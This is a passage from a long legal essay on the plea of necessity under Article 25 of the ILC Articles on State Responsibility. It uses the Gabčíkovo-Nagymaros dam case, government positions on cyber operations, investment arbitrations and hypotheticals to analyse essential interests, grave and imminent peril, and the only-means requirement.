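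Necessity is a defence to a claim for breach, so a state has nothing to excuse if the obligation no longer exists. The 1977 treaty had no clause allowing either state to leave, so without Czechoslovakia's agreement Hungary could end it only on the limited grounds in the law of treaties.

Hungary also relied on those grounds, without success. It argued that the treaty had become impossible to perform, but the treaty itself allowed the two states to adjust the project, and joint operation had broken down originally because Hungary stopped work. It cited the political and economic changes since 1977, which the court considered too loosely connected to the purpose of the dams. It also cited Czechoslovakia's breach, but Hungary had given notice of termination in May 1992, and Czechoslovakia did not divert the Danube until October. Hungary's last argument was that environmental law had changed,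 but the treaty's provisions on water and nature already allowed the two states to take new law into account by agreement.

### The ruling on the diversion

Slovakia defended Variant C on three grounds, none of which was necessity. It first argued that a state may carry out a treaty as closely as possible when its partner makes exact performance impossible. The court did not decide whether such a principle exists, because Variant C fell outside the treaty either way. The treaty provided for joint ownership and operation, but Czechoslovakia had taken sole control of the water.

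Slovakia next argued that Czechoslovakia had a duty to limit its losses. The court replied that failing to limit losses can reduce the compensation a state receives, but the duty to limit them cannot make a wrongful act lawful. Finally, Slovakia called the diversion a countermeasure against Hungary's breach. The court agreed that Hungary had acted wrongfully first and that Czechoslovakia had repeatedly asked it to resume work. But it found that taking most of a shared river was out of proportion to the injury, because Hungary still had a right to a fair share of the Danube despite its breach.

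The judges held, by nine votes to six, that Czechoslovakia had been entitled to build Variant C on its own territory. It could still have abandoned the works if the two states had reached agreement. But the judges also held, by ten votes to five, that Czechoslovakia had not been entitled to put the works into operation.

Since both states had committed wrongs, each owed the other compensation, and the court suggested they could settle the matter by cancelling their claims. It told them to negotiate, to run the existing works jointly unless they agreed otherwise, and to "look afresh" at the environmental effects under current standards. It did not order Hungary to build Nagymaros, which had no purpose without peak operation, or Slovakia to demolish the dam at Čunovo.

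### Did the court avoid the science?

In *Buds to Blossom Later* (2022), Boldizsár Nagy argues that the court avoided the dispute's central question of how a state should act when harm may be irreversible but the science is unsettled. Nagy was one of Hungary's counsel and openly writes as a supporter of its position.

Hungary had relied on the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. By the time of the hearings, Slovakia accepted this formula in general but denied that the facts called for it. Nagy says the court should have asked whether Hungary had identified a real hazard, and whether the uncertainty was great enough to justify pausing work for further study. James Crawford, who revised the ILC's article on necessity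 and had been counsel for Hungary, likewise found it surprising that the court "chose to sidestep" the principle.

Nagy also objects to how the court handled the evidence. The judges said they did not need to decide which side's science was better founded, but in the next paragraph they found that the evidence did not show that the Nagymaros reservoir would become a grave peril. Nagy asks how they could know this without weighing the competing studies. The court called the danger uncertain partly because the operating rules were unsettled, but in Nagy's view the harm would have been certain if the plant had run in peak mode as designed.

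The best reply draws on the legal scholar Leslie-Anne Duvic-Paoli's point that necessity requires a higher level of risk than the duty to prevent environmental harm, as reported in *The Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Case and Water Law* (Fitzmaurice, 2022). Duvic-Paoli was criticising the court for overlooking that a risk too small to support necessity might still trigger the duty of prevention, but the distinction also supports the court's ruling on the plea. A state may have good reason to take precautions against an uncertain harm without having an excuse for breaking a treaty with its neighbour. If doubt about the harm were enough to establish necessity, a state could abandon almost any treaty for a large construction project by commissioning a study that found gaps in the evidence.

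The timing also supports the court's decision. The court had to judge Hungary's conduct in 1989, three years before the Rio Declaration, and Nagy concedes that even in 1997 the "time was not ripe" for the precautionary principle to decide the case. In any case, precaution would more easily justify a pause for research than the permanent abandonment of Nagymaros, which Hungary announced less than six months after suspending work.

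The court also did not need to settle every scientific dispute to reject the plea. Hungary's own experts had said that they could not evaluate the effects, and both states accepted that Budapest could treat river water if its wells failed. The court's reasoning is weaker on the Szigetköz wetlands, where it said only that Hungary "seemed" able to control the distribution of water "at least partially". It did not ask whether partial control would have saved the wetlands, a scientific question it needed to answer before finding that Hungary had other means of protecting them. Nagy's criticism therefore identifies a gap in the court's reasoning, but the plea would still have failed because Hungary had not established a peril.

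### The dispute since 1997

Hungary's main predictions remain untested, because Nagymaros was never built and the Gabčíkovo plant has run more or less continuously instead of in peak mode. Nagy accepts that the danger to the groundwater has fallen, because the Danube became much cleaner after the collapse of communist-era heavy industry and under European Union rules. The wetlands have fared worse. A 2017 study by Mária Petrášová-Šibíková and colleagues, which Nagy quotes, found that floodplain forest at all three of its sites had deteriorated over 23 years.

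The two governments were still negotiating a settlement in 2025. In July, Hungary's energy minister confirmed that a draft deal existed and that Hungary would not build Nagymaros, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungary, Slovakia close to deal on Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros HPP, Hungarian energy minister confirms* (2025). Portfolio's *Another turn of the tide for the Bős-Nagymaros hydropower plant?* (2025) reported that a Slovak opposition party had already attacked the draft for giving Hungary electricity from Gabčíkovo at cost price for decades.

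A drought revived the dispute in August 2026, when Hungary asked Slovakia to release more water from Gabčíkovo. Ta3's *Nízky Dunaj vyvoláva spor* (2026) reports that Slovakia's environment minister refused, saying that his country's international commitment was 400 cubic metres a second. The two states had agreed on that figure in 1995 as a yearly average for the old riverbed, under a temporary agreement that was due to expire 14 days after the judgment. STVR's *Slovakia Continues Water Support for Hungary* reports that the minister also denied holding water back to generate more electricity, and that low water forced Hungary's Paks nuclear plant to cut its output.

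## Which interests count as essential, and how they are weighed against the rights breached

Because Hungary's plea failed on other grounds, the ICJ left open how to weigh a state's essential interest against those of the state it harms. States can usually show easily that they are protecting an essential interest. The rule against seriously impairing another state's essential interests is less settled, because the ILC's explanation of the rule differs from its wording.

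### Why there is no list

Under the International Law Commission's approach, whether an interest is essential depends on all the circumstances, not on a fixed list. Manton recounts Roberto Ago's reason, which was that the interest must be exceptionally important to the particular state asserting it, and states differ. Fishing may feed and employ most of the people on an island but matter little to a large neighbour bound by the same treaty. A list would have to treat fishing the same way for both, so it would be either too generous to the neighbour or too harsh on the island.

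Ago's examples of essential interests were the state's existence, its political or economic survival, the working of its essential services, internal peace, the survival of part of its population, and the environment of its territory. In the dam case, the ICJ accepted that the environment of a state's territory could be an essential interest. Arbitrators hearing foreign investors' claims over Argentina's financial crisis accepted that economic collapse could threaten an essential interest, and some of them named particular services. In 2010 one tribunal held that water and sewerage were vital to nearly ten million people in and around Buenos Aires, and another counted affordable electricity as an essential interest too.

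Other arbitrators in the Argentine cases applied a stricter test. In 2007 the tribunals in *Enron* and *Sempra* rejected the plea because the crisis had not threatened Argentina's very existence and independence. Ago had rejected such a narrow test, and the *Impregilo* tribunal did too in 2011. It accepted "subsidiary but nonetheless 'essential' interests", such as a state's ability to provide for its people's fundamental needs. The dam case also supports the broader view, since nobody thought the drying out of the Szigetköz would threaten Hungary's existence.

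### What governments call essential in cyberspace

The most recent evidence comes from government statements on how international law applies to cyber operations. Necessity is attractive here because a victim often cannot tell who is attacking it. A state may take countermeasures only against a state that has broken the law, but Germany and the Netherlands say that a state can plead necessity before it has identified the attacker. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, a web page from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, collects these and other statements.

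| Government | What it names as essential | What it says about other states' interests |
|---|---|---|
| France (2019) | A "vital interest", with no examples | The measures must not seriously harm a vital interest of the state concerned |
| Netherlands (2019) | The electricity grid, water supply and banking system | The breach must not seriously interfere with the essential interests of another state or of the international community |
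| Germany (2021) | Certain critical infrastructure, and the protection of citizens against serious physical harm | Relies on the ILC's conditions without restating this one |
| Norway (2021) | No examples | The state may set aside only obligations "of lesser weight or urgency" |
| Czech Republic (2024) | No examples | The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of another state or of the international community |

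Under Germany's statement, an interest can be essential because of what the attackers target and how much the country relies on it, or because of the harm they could do. An attack on a small chemical works could therefore affect an essential interest if it might poison the people living nearby, even if the works appears on no official list. Germany adds that the more important an interest is to the basic functioning of the state, the less grave the peril has to be. This turns two separate conditions of Article 25 into a sliding scale, which the ILC's text does not provide for.

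The Dutch government says that a state might plead necessity if nearly the whole internet became inaccessible or the financial markets suffered severe shocks, but that a mere impediment or inconvenience is not enough. The Czech and German governments agree that the damage need not be physical.

Costa Rica, where ransomware attacks disrupted finance, social security and healthcare systems in 2022, accepts that necessity applies to cyber operations. It names finance, healthcare, energy, water and sanitation as critical infrastructure, but does so when describing the threat, not when discussing the plea. Thailand (2025) also accepts the plea, but lists critical sectors in a separate paragraph on which cyber operations violate sovereignty. That list ranges from national defence to telecommunications and logistics. If every sector on it were an essential interest, the term would cover most of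 a modern economy. A government can have good reason to guard a sector closely at home, but that does not entitle it to breach another state's rights whenever someone attacks that sector.

Not every government relies on the plea. Colombia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Colombia's National Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (2025) has headings for self-defence, countermeasures and retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts), but none for necessity. This does not show that Colombia rejects the plea, since a government may accept a defence it does not discuss. New Zealand has less need of the plea to excuse breaches of sovereignty because, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*, it holds that territorial sovereignty does not prohibit necessary defensive measures with minimally destructive effects.

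These documents all set out general positions rather than defend particular operations, so they are good evidence of what governments believe the law to be but weaker evidence of what states do. They also suggest that the ILC was right not to list essential interests, because the governments that give examples choose different ones and treat them as illustrations.

### Whether the test excludes anything

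Mongolia and the ILC member Christopher Pinto complained in 1980 that "essential interest" was vague. If what counts as essential depends on the circumstances, no type of interest is excluded in advance, and a tribunal will hesitate to tell a government what matters to its own country.

A tribunal can still ask whose interest is at stake. The ILC refers to the interests of "the State and its people", which leaves out those of the politicians in office. In *Von Pezold v Zimbabwe* (2015), Zimbabwe pleaded necessity in response to a claim over the occupation of farms by settlers and war veterans. The tribunal found that the occupations threatened only the political survival of the government and its president, who depended on the occupiers' support. It noted that Zimbabwe had declared no state of emergency, that voters had rejected the land reforms in a referendum, and that the police could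 have controlled the situation. The fact about the police shows that Zimbabwe had other means available. The referendum is better evidence of whose interest was in danger, because it showed that the public did not want what the government wanted.

Manton accepts a loose first test because the later ones are stricter. European states may suspend some human rights in a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", and the European Court of Human Rights reviews these suspensions in a similar way. Manton reports that, as of 2016, the court had never rejected a government's claim to be facing such an emergency. Instead, it examined whether the situation strictly required the measures taken.

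The parallel supports leaving the term open only where a court can apply the stricter tests. People in Europe can take their government to the European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings are binding, but a state injured by a plea of necessity often has no such court. In a diplomatic dispute without a judge, the government making the plea can largely decide for itself that its interest is essential, and so that it meets the first condition.

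### Interests that belong to everyone

Suppose a derelict satellite is about to hit another and fill a crowded orbit with debris. A state with no satellites of its own could steer the derelict away, but the state that owns it refuses permission. If the first state acted anyway, it could plead necessity on behalf of everyone who uses the orbit, because Article 25, unlike the 1980 draft, also covers interests of the international community.

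It is doubtful whether customary law goes this far. James Crawford, who oversaw the change, later called it a "progressive development", the ILC's term for new rather than settled law. Manton finds little state practice to support it. The best early example is Russia's protection of fur seals in the 1890s, but Russia may simply have been protecting its own trade. Such mixed motives are probably common, since few states are indifferent to a danger that threatens everyone. A government whose people use satellite navigation, for example, can plead their interest without claiming to act for the world, so states have little reason to test the wider plea.

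The ILC's explanation also leaves out the people of another individual state. It mentions only the invoking state, its people and the international community. Emanuela-Chiara Gillard raised the possibility in 2013 that states could rely on necessity to bring aid to civilians in Syria without the government's consent. To fit the ILC's terms, they would have to present the survival of Syrian civilians as a concern of the whole international community. That argument is plausible, but Manton knows of no state that has made it.

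One reason for caution about extending the plea to a state acting for humanity is that the state chooses its own cause and nobody has appointed it. A state protecting its own water supply, by contrast, knows what it stands to lose and will usually stop when the danger has passed. The requirement not to seriously impair other states' essential interests matters more when a state acts for humanity, because the state harmed may be the only one that objects.

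### Serious impairment or a balance of interests

Article 25 allows the plea only if the act would not "seriously impair" an essential interest of the states owed the obligation or of the international community as a whole. In its commentary, the ILC restates this, "in other words", as a rule that the interest relied on "must outweigh all other considerations", but this is a different test.

A state might face a river flood that will overwhelm a city of 300,000 before anyone can evacuate it. Engineers can save the city only by opening a floodgate that a treaty obliges the state to keep shut. The water will then pour into a valley in the neighbouring state. The neighbour has already moved everyone out, but the valley contains the power station that supplies a third of that country's electricity, and repairs will take all winter.

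The plea fails under the wording of Article 25, because electricity supply is an essential interest, losing a third of it for a winter is a serious impairment, and the number of people saved upstream makes no difference. It succeeds under the ILC's explanation, because the lives of a city's population outweigh a winter of power cuts.

An act can also pass the test in the article but fail the other test. Suppose the flood threatens one important refinery instead of a city, and the diverted water spreads thinly over farmland in six states that are parties to the treaty. No state suffers a serious loss, so the act passes the test in the article. But if the six states together lose far more than the refinery is worth, the refinery may not outweigh "all other considerations", and the plea would then fail.

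Ago originally proposed that the plea should fail if it sacrificed an interest "comparable or superior" to the one saved. The ILC's drafting committee replaced this with the present wording for clarity. Its chairman, Stephan Verosta, insisted that the meaning had not changed and that the text still implied a comparison. Manton therefore prefers the balancing test. The ICJ's dam judgment, which the commentary cites on this point, does not help in choosing between the two readings.

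The *Von Pezold* tribunal read the article literally. It held that Zimbabwe had discriminated on racial grounds, and that this breached an obligation owed to the international community as a whole and so impaired that community's essential interest. It did not explain why the impairment was serious. If every breach of such an obligation counted as a serious impairment, necessity could never excuse one, and the word "seriously" would be redundant. The tribunal could have reached the same result more simply, because the ILC lists the ban on racial discrimination among the peremptory norms, which necessity cannot override.

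Recent government statements mostly follow Article 25. The French, Dutch and Czech governments speak of serious harm, interference or impairment, though the Dutch statement ends with a stricter version that omits "serious" and allows no interference at all with another state's essential interests. Only Norway uses comparative language, in a phrase that also appears in the ILC's commentary. These governments may have been summarising Article 25 without noticing the difference, so their choice of words deserves only modest weight.

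The literal reading gives a blameless neighbour protection that does not shrink as the other state's emergency grows. Under a pure balance, a populous country could nearly always point to more people in danger than a small one. But the literal reading means that the engineers' state commits a wrong by saving 300,000 lives if doing so sacrifices a winter's electricity, which is hard to defend in a rule meant for extreme cases. Manton proposes as a compromise that the interest saved must *clearly* outweigh the interest harmed. The flooded city would pass that test, and the neighbour would win a close case. Until a tribunal settles the point, a state can be confident of meeting this condition only if its act satisfies both readings.

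### Comparing unlike interests

The flood example is easy because most people rank lives above electricity. Sloane argues that international law has no agreed ranking for harder cases. Many national legal systems excuse a person who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm. The person must choose correctly, because a court will judge the choice by the community's values, not the defendant's. Sloane argues that this works because a legislature has already expressed those values in its laws, and a court with compulsory authority can apply them to a case the legislature did not foresee.

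States have no common legislature, and often no court. Sloane adds that officials owe their first loyalty to their own people and might betray that loyalty by giving a foreign country's interests equal weight. He thinks it unrealistic to expect them to weigh the two states' interests against each other. Charles de Visscher, a Belgian jurist, made a similar objection in 1916, two years after Germany had put its own interests ahead of Belgium's existence.

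Manton replies that international law already requires difficult comparisons. Force used in self-defence must be proportionate to the threat, and countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury. Neither comparison is quite the same as the one necessity requires, because a state that attacked or broke the law first can more fairly bear the risk of a mistake than a blameless state facing a plea of necessity.

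Ago thought the balance was usually obvious. In the *Orinoco* case of 1905, the danger of war between Venezuela and Colombia was weighed against a French company's mining and transport concession. Manton adds that an emergency grave enough for the plea will seldom coincide with an equally grave one in the state whose rights are breached. But the *Orinoco* case set a public danger against a commercial loss, which is the easiest kind of comparison, so it offers little guidance for weighing one state's drinking water against another's harvest.

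Comparing urgency as well as importance resolves some of these cases. In one of Manton's examples, a tsunami destroys a state's crops, and the state stops delivering food it owes to another state. Both populations need to eat, so the interests are equally important. But if the second state has food in its shops and the first does not, the first state's need is more urgent. Once the second state's stocks also run low, the interests are equal and the plea should fail.

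Sloane wants tribunals to keep weighing interests, but to do it openly and with human dignity and welfare as the guide instead of the preservation of states. That would help in the flood example, where one side's loss is measured in lives. Where people on both sides would suffer in different ways, his proposal makes the tribunal's choice visible but provides no method for making it.

### Who speaks for those outside the case

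A court hears from the parties to a case, but an emergency measure can also harm others. Article 25 mentions the states to which the obligation is owed and the international community. If the diverted floodwater runs on into a country that never joined the river treaty, that country's losses do not count individually under the article's wording, though they might count under the ILC's explanation, which refers to "all other considerations". The country may also have its own claim under another rule, and the upstream state would need a separate defence to that claim.

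Foreign investors bring their own claims under treaties made by their home states, which raises the question of whose essential interests count. The *Enron* and *Sempra* tribunals counted the investors' own essential interests and found that Argentina had seriously impaired them. The *Impregilo* tribunal refused to count them. Manton agrees with that refusal, because the condition against impairing essential interests exists to protect the equality of states, and a company is not a state's equal. No tribunal that considered the home state's interests found that Argentina had seriously impaired an essential one. If only the home state's interests count, this condition will rarely help an investor.

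Refusing outright to consider the individuals behind a state may go too far, since a state's essential interests include those of its people. In a German case on Argentina's unpaid debts, Judge Lübbe-Wolff argued in dissent that tasks on which citizens' life and health depend generally take precedence over paying creditors on time. But she made an exception for cases where equally essential interests were at stake on the creditors' side. A pension fund whose members would lose their means of support has a stronger case under that exception than a bank that would merely make a smaller profit.

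In most disputes, no one represents the international community. The ILC's Articles allow any state to complain when another breaches an obligation owed to that community as a whole, but the complaining state still needs a court with jurisdiction. In *Von Pezold*, arbitrators appointed to hear a dispute about farms had to decide for themselves what the community's interest was.

In a cyber emergency, a state may not be able to identify the people its response would affect. Norway says that a state under attack may, under certain conditions, disable infrastructure in an uninvolved country if the attackers are using it. A server disabled this way might also hold a hospital's records or run a water company's pumps, possibly in another country. The defending state has to judge those interests within hours, without inside knowledge of the server, and before the hospital or water company knows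 that it is about to act.

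## Grave and imminent peril when harm is uncertain or distant

A state can plead necessity to protect an essential interest only if a "grave and imminent peril" threatens that interest. The harm must be serious enough to count as grave and close enough to count as imminent. Both judgments are predictions, because the state must act before the harm occurs to prevent it. The test is difficult to apply when a terrible harm is unlikely, or when a likely harm is decades away.

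### Gravity and the Ottoman debt

Tribunals have said little about the gravity of the peril, and Manton observes that they tend to merge it with the question of whether an essential interest is at stake. Treating the two separately would provide a useful check on the plea, because a tribunal can hardly find that a state's economy is not essential, but it can find that a particular payment would not have endangered the economy.

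The Permanent Court of Arbitration made a finding of that kind in *Russian Claim for Interest on Indemnities* (1912), a dispute over the Ottoman debt to Russia. According to the award, a Russian commission put Russian subjects' war losses at 6,186,543 francs, which the Ottoman Empire paid in instalments between 1884 and 1902. The claimants then asked for about 20 million francs in compound interest for the delay.

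The empire pleaded that it could not have paid sooner. The arbitrators accepted that its finances had been in extremely serious difficulty from 1881 to 1902, and that insurrections and wars had consumed much of its revenue. But in the same years it had borrowed at favourable rates and paid off a large part of its public debt, which Russia estimated at 350 million francs. The six million francs owed to the Russian claimants was less than 2 per cent of that. The arbitrators thought it an exaggeration to say that paying or borrowing so little would have put the empire in danger. The empire still won the case because the arbitrators held that Russia had given up its claim to interest.

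Under the award, the gravity of the peril depends on how much difference the breach makes. The empire was in grave trouble, but this debt was a small part of it, and a state cannot excuse every default by showing that it is in general difficulty. This test is weak when a state has many creditors. A government that owed six million francs to each of sixty creditors could fail it against every one of them, even if paying them all would ruin the government. A fair tribunal would have to consider such debts together.

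The International Law Commission treats Russia's concession about "self-destructive" treaty duties as the arbitrators' own standard, although the arbitrators also applied a lower one. A self-destruction test would be too strict for Article 25, which protects interests other than survival. For example, losing a city's water supply can be a grave harm even if the state is certain to survive.

Elsewhere the arbitrators remarked that a liability would support the plea if it imperilled the state's existence, "however little". They did not develop the point, but it suggests that a small danger may be enough when the state's survival is at stake.

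### Imminence and the far-off peril

The International Court of Justice gave its fullest account of imminence in the dam case. It said that "peril" evokes risk, which distinguishes it from damage that has already happened. The court equated imminence with "immediacy" or "proximity" and said that it requires far more than possibility. It added that a long-term peril might still be imminent if it was "certain and inevitable".

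Manton argues that this addition abolishes the requirement it was meant to explain, because a harm forty years away is not close. In Manton's view, the court replaced imminence with likelihood. A harm's closeness in time then matters mainly as evidence, because near harms are easier to predict and leave less time for other remedies.

Imminence could keep a separate meaning if it referred to the time left to act rather than the date of the harm. A peril would then be imminent when the last good chance to prevent it was about to pass. A harm certain to arrive in forty years would not qualify if a state could prevent it just as well by acting ten years from now. In 1893, Russia banned sealing in an area of the high seas because it feared that unrestricted hunting would exterminate the fur seals there. The seals might have survived another season or two, but the next season was about to open,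 and Russia's foreign minister relied on that to justify immediate measures. Reading imminence this way accounts for urgency better than the court's formula does, but the court did not adopt it.

### Whether a state must prove certainty

James Crawford, then revising the draft article for the International Law Commission, argued in 1999 that a state should not have to prove that a peril would certainly have occurred, because a peril is by definition something that has not yet occurred. The commission's 2001 commentary follows him in part. It accepts some uncertainty as long as the evidence reasonably available to the state when it acted "clearly established" the peril. The commission had in mind subjects such as conservation and the safety of large structures, on which informed experts may disagree.

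Suppose inspectors find cracks in a dam, and most engineers who examine it expect it to fail within days. The government releases the water, breaching a treaty with the state downstream, and repairs later show that the dam would have held. Under the ILC's approach, this discovery does not defeat the plea, because a tribunal judges the danger on what the government could reasonably have known at the time. The same rule should count against a government that refused to inspect the dam, because it could have obtained better evidence.

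The ILC quotes the court's words about certain and inevitable harm just before giving its own view of uncertainty, so it evidently saw no conflict between them. They do not conflict for near perils, because the court demanded certainty only where the harm was far off. Manton's criticism that the court set an impossible standard is therefore too broad.

The court's version and the ILC's are hard to reconcile when a peril is distant. Damage to a fishery or a coastline is often slow, and nobody can be certain about it forty years ahead. The court seems to have meant certainty as a condition. It said only that a certain peril *might* qualify, which doesn't rule out an uncertain one, but it went on to dismiss the dangers from the Nagymaros reservoir as long-term and, "above all", uncertain. The ILC's version is more workable, although Manton points out that the word "clearly", which Crawford had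 not used, fits awkwardly with scientific doubt. Neither the court nor the ILC says how probable the harm must be.

### A hypothetical: peril A and peril B

Two hypothetical perils show how much that omission matters. A peril's expected death toll is the number of people it would kill multiplied by the chance that it happens.

- **Peril A** has a 2 per cent chance of killing 10 million people this year, so the expected number of deaths is 200,000.
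- **Peril B** has a 98 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people in forty years, so the expected number of deaths is 9,800.

Both perils are grave. The expected harm from peril A is about twenty times greater, and giving less weight to deaths in the distant future would widen the gap. But peril B fares better under most of the legal tests.

| Test | Peril A | Peril B |
|---|---|---|
| The harm must be near, or else certain and inevitable (1997 judgment) | Fails, because the harm is near but no more than possible | Comes close to passing, because the harm is distant but almost certain |
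| The state must clearly establish the peril on the evidence available (2001 commentary) | Passes only if a proven 2 per cent risk counts as a peril | Passes if the forecast is sound and the harm need not be near |
| The harm must be likely | Fails | Passes |
| The state need only show that nobody can reasonably exclude the harm | Passes | Passes if the harm need not be near |

The court's words, read literally, also exclude peril B, since 98 per cent is not certainty. But no forty-year forecast could be much more certain, so if the court's exception for distant harm is to cover anything, it should cover peril B.

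Peril A could qualify under the ILC's wording, depending on what a state must clearly establish. If it must establish the risk, a 2 per cent chance based on sound evidence is enough, and the court's remark that "peril" evokes risk supports this reading. If it must establish that the harm will probably happen, peril A does not qualify, however good the evidence is. Manton's own test requires a "likely" peril, so it would also exclude peril A. Dropping the certainty requirement therefore does not help a state facing an improbable catastrophe unless the law also accepts low probabilities.

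Crawford considered a text covering a peril "the occurrence of which could not reasonably be excluded on the best information available", but decided not to propose it.

### Arguments for and against precaution

Crawford's unused text came close to writing into the plea the Rio Declaration's precautionary principle, on which Hungary had relied.

Manton supports giving the precautionary principle some influence. Environmental damage is often irreversible and can build up in steps too small to notice, so a state that waits for certainty may act too late. Following Vaughan Lowe's account of sustainable development, Manton suggests that the principle can affect how courts apply other rules, without claiming that it binds states as a separate rule. In a 2010 dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the ICJ similarly said that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting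 their river treaty. Applied to necessity, the principle would lower the likelihood of harm that a state must show when the science is unsettled. The state would still need positive scientific evidence of danger, and much of Hungary's evidence showed gaps in knowledge instead.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply precaution well beyond the environment. They argue that it obliges states to regulate artificial intelligence because of the risk of human extinction, although experts disagree about how large that risk is. They do not argue that the risk would excuse a breach of another state's rights.

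The main reason for keeping precaution out of the plea is that a blameless state would bear a certain loss to guard against a peril that may never materialise. The Rio Declaration encourages states to act early to protect the environment, but it does not say that such a state must give up its rights to make this possible. If fifty states each broke a treaty because of a separate peril with a 2 per cent chance of happening, on average forty-nine of the breaches would prove unnecessary. Small probabilities are also easy to assert and hard to disprove. A government could claim a tiny chance of a loss so enormous that the expected harm would outweigh almost any treaty.

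Crawford found the arguments "rather evenly balanced" and left precaution out of the article because he wanted to keep the plea narrow. A compromise would require a lower probability when the possible harm is greater, provided that the estimate rests on evidence other states can check. Peril A would then qualify if scientists had measured the 2 per cent, but not if officials had guessed it. This would address the worry about invented catastrophes, but not the forty-nine neighbours' complaint. It would also go further than either the court or the ILC has gone.

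### The climate opinion of 2025

The ICJ has since combined probability with magnitude, but for a different rule, the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. In its climate opinion of July 2025, which appears in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), the court said that whether an activity poses a risk of significant harm depends on both how probable the harm is and how severe it would be. States must consider long-term risks, and should not delay preventive action because the science is uncertain. Weighing probability and severity together would put peril A well ahead of peril B.

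In discussing state responsibility, the opinion covers attribution, causation and reparation but does not mention the plea of necessity, so the court did not revisit what it had said in 1997 about certain and inevitable harm. Its approach to prevention is also hard to apply to necessity, because the duty of prevention restrains a state from harming others. Reading that duty in a precautionary way protects neighbouring states, but reading necessity that way would let a state harm them on weaker evidence.

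### Climate change, asteroids and solar geoengineering

**Climate change.** Uncertainty about the harm is the smallest obstacle to a plea of necessity based on climate change. The court found in its 2025 advisory opinion that greenhouse gas emissions are already causing significant harm, including rising seas. Suppose a low-lying state closes a foreign-owned coal power station in breach of an investment treaty. The peril to its coast is grave and well established, but one power station makes almost no difference to the sea level, just as six million francs made little difference to the Ottoman Empire. The state could reply that, according to the opinion, activities that are insignificant in isolation can add up to a significant risk. But the court concluded from this that states need to respond to climate change together, which does little to help a state that breaks a treaty alone. A state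 would have a better claim if it built a sea wall through a treaty-protected wetland to save a town, because the wall would remove the danger to that town.

**Asteroid deflection.** A 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in outer space. Suppose astronomers calculate a 2 per cent chance that an asteroid will hit a populated region in ten years, and only a nuclear explosion could deflect it. This is close to peril A, except that the harm is further off and observatories in other countries can check the figure. If the estimate is sound, there is a 98 per cent chance that further tracking will rule out an impact, so a state should keep watching while it still has time. But if the risk is still 2 per cent at the last useful launch date, a rule that required certainty would forbid the only defence while it could still work. The case for precaution is strongest here, because the probability is measurable,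 the harm could be immense and the deadline is real. The launching state would still have to consider whether a failed deflection might move the point of impact into another country.

**Solar geoengineering.** A state suffering deadly heatwaves might spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. It could point to strong evidence of the danger from heat, but the particles might also change rainfall and ruin harvests elsewhere. Precaution applies to both risks, so a tribunal that accepts uncertain evidence that the heat will get worse should accept equally uncertain evidence of drought abroad when it asks whether the spraying would seriously impair other states' essential interests. A lower standard of proof might therefore help the states opposing the spraying as much as the state that wants to do it. The court's 2025 opinion supports caution about the spraying in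 general terms, since the court expects states to use technologies that pose further risks "with prudence and caution".

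## The requirement that the breach be the only way

A state that proves a grave and imminent peril must also show that breaking its obligation was the only way to avert the peril. Hungary failed this test in the dam case, and several other states have failed it since. Critics say no state could pass it if judges took the words literally.

### What counts as another way

"Necessary" can mean anything from convenient to indispensable, as the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body remarked in a dispute over Korean beef imports. Article 25 uses the strict sense, which James Crawford summarized as "only" means "only". According to the International Law Commission, the plea fails if the state had other lawful means, even if they were more costly or less convenient. Roberto Ago wrote in 1980 that a state must choose a lawful course even if it is "much more onerous".

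The other means may depend on the cooperation of other states or organizations. The commission gives the example of a threatened fishery, where the regional fisheries agency might adopt conservation measures. By the same logic, a state should normally ask permission from the state whose rights are at stake, because consent would remove the need for a breach. The commission doesn't say how long a state must wait for an answer. But an agency that needs a year to agree cannot prevent a harm due next month, so a tribunal should not count it as another means.

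The plea also does not cover conduct beyond what is strictly necessary, so a state that takes a neighbour's water to supply homes in an emergency cannot also use that water to irrigate its cotton fields.

### Guinea, Burundi and Israel

In October 1997 Guinea arrested the Saiga, a ship that had been selling diesel to fishing boats off its coast. The ship's flag state, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, took the dispute to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). The French text of the judgment, ITLOS's *Navire « Saiga » (No. 2)* (1999), sets out Guinea's defence. Guinea enforced its customs laws up to 250 kilometres from the coast, well into its exclusive economic zone, where a coastal state controls natural resources but can apply customs law only to artificial islands and similar structures. Guinea said that untaxed fuel sales there cost it, as a developing country, considerable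 revenue.

Guinea first relied on a general right to protect its "public interest". The judges rejected this argument because it would let a coastal state ban any activity in the zone that it considered bad for its economy. On necessity, they found no evidence that Guinea faced a grave and imminent peril. They added that extending its customs laws into the zone was not the only way to protect Guinea's interest in maximising tax revenue, however essential that interest might be.

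ITLOS named no alternative, but a Guinean law quoted in the judgment suggests one. The law already punished owners of licensed fishing boats who bought fuel from unauthorised suppliers. Guinea issued the licences, so it could have put pressure on the buyers or charged them more for the right to fish.

Burundi lost on the same condition in *Libyan Arab Foreign Investment Company (Lafico) and the Republic of Burundi* (1991). Libya and Burundi had set up a joint company to invest in Burundi's economy and had agreed not to violate the shareholders' rights. Burundi later expelled every Libyan on its territory, citing national security, and barred Libyans from entering, which shut the Libyan shareholder out of the company. The arbitrators declined to say whether the International Law Commission was right to codify necessity, but held that Burundi's measures did not appear to have been the only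 means of protecting an essential interest.

Burundi had not investigated whether the people it expelled were a threat. Without such an investigation, a government will struggle to show that expelling all of them was the only way to protect itself.

The third case concerned the barrier that Israel was building in the occupied West Bank, which Israel said it needed to stop attacks. In its 2004 advisory opinion *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall in the OPT*, the ICJ found that the barrier was not the only means of protecting Israel's interests against that danger. Manton notes that the finding concerned the barrier "along the route chosen". Israel therefore had to justify the route as well as the decision to build. A barrier on Israel's own territory might have kept attackers out without crossing occupied land, but the court did not compare routes or say what else Israel could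 have done. In *Smoke, Mirrors and Killer Whales*, Scobbie finds the opinion's reasoning sparse in places and assumes that the judges bargained over the wording to reach near unanimity.

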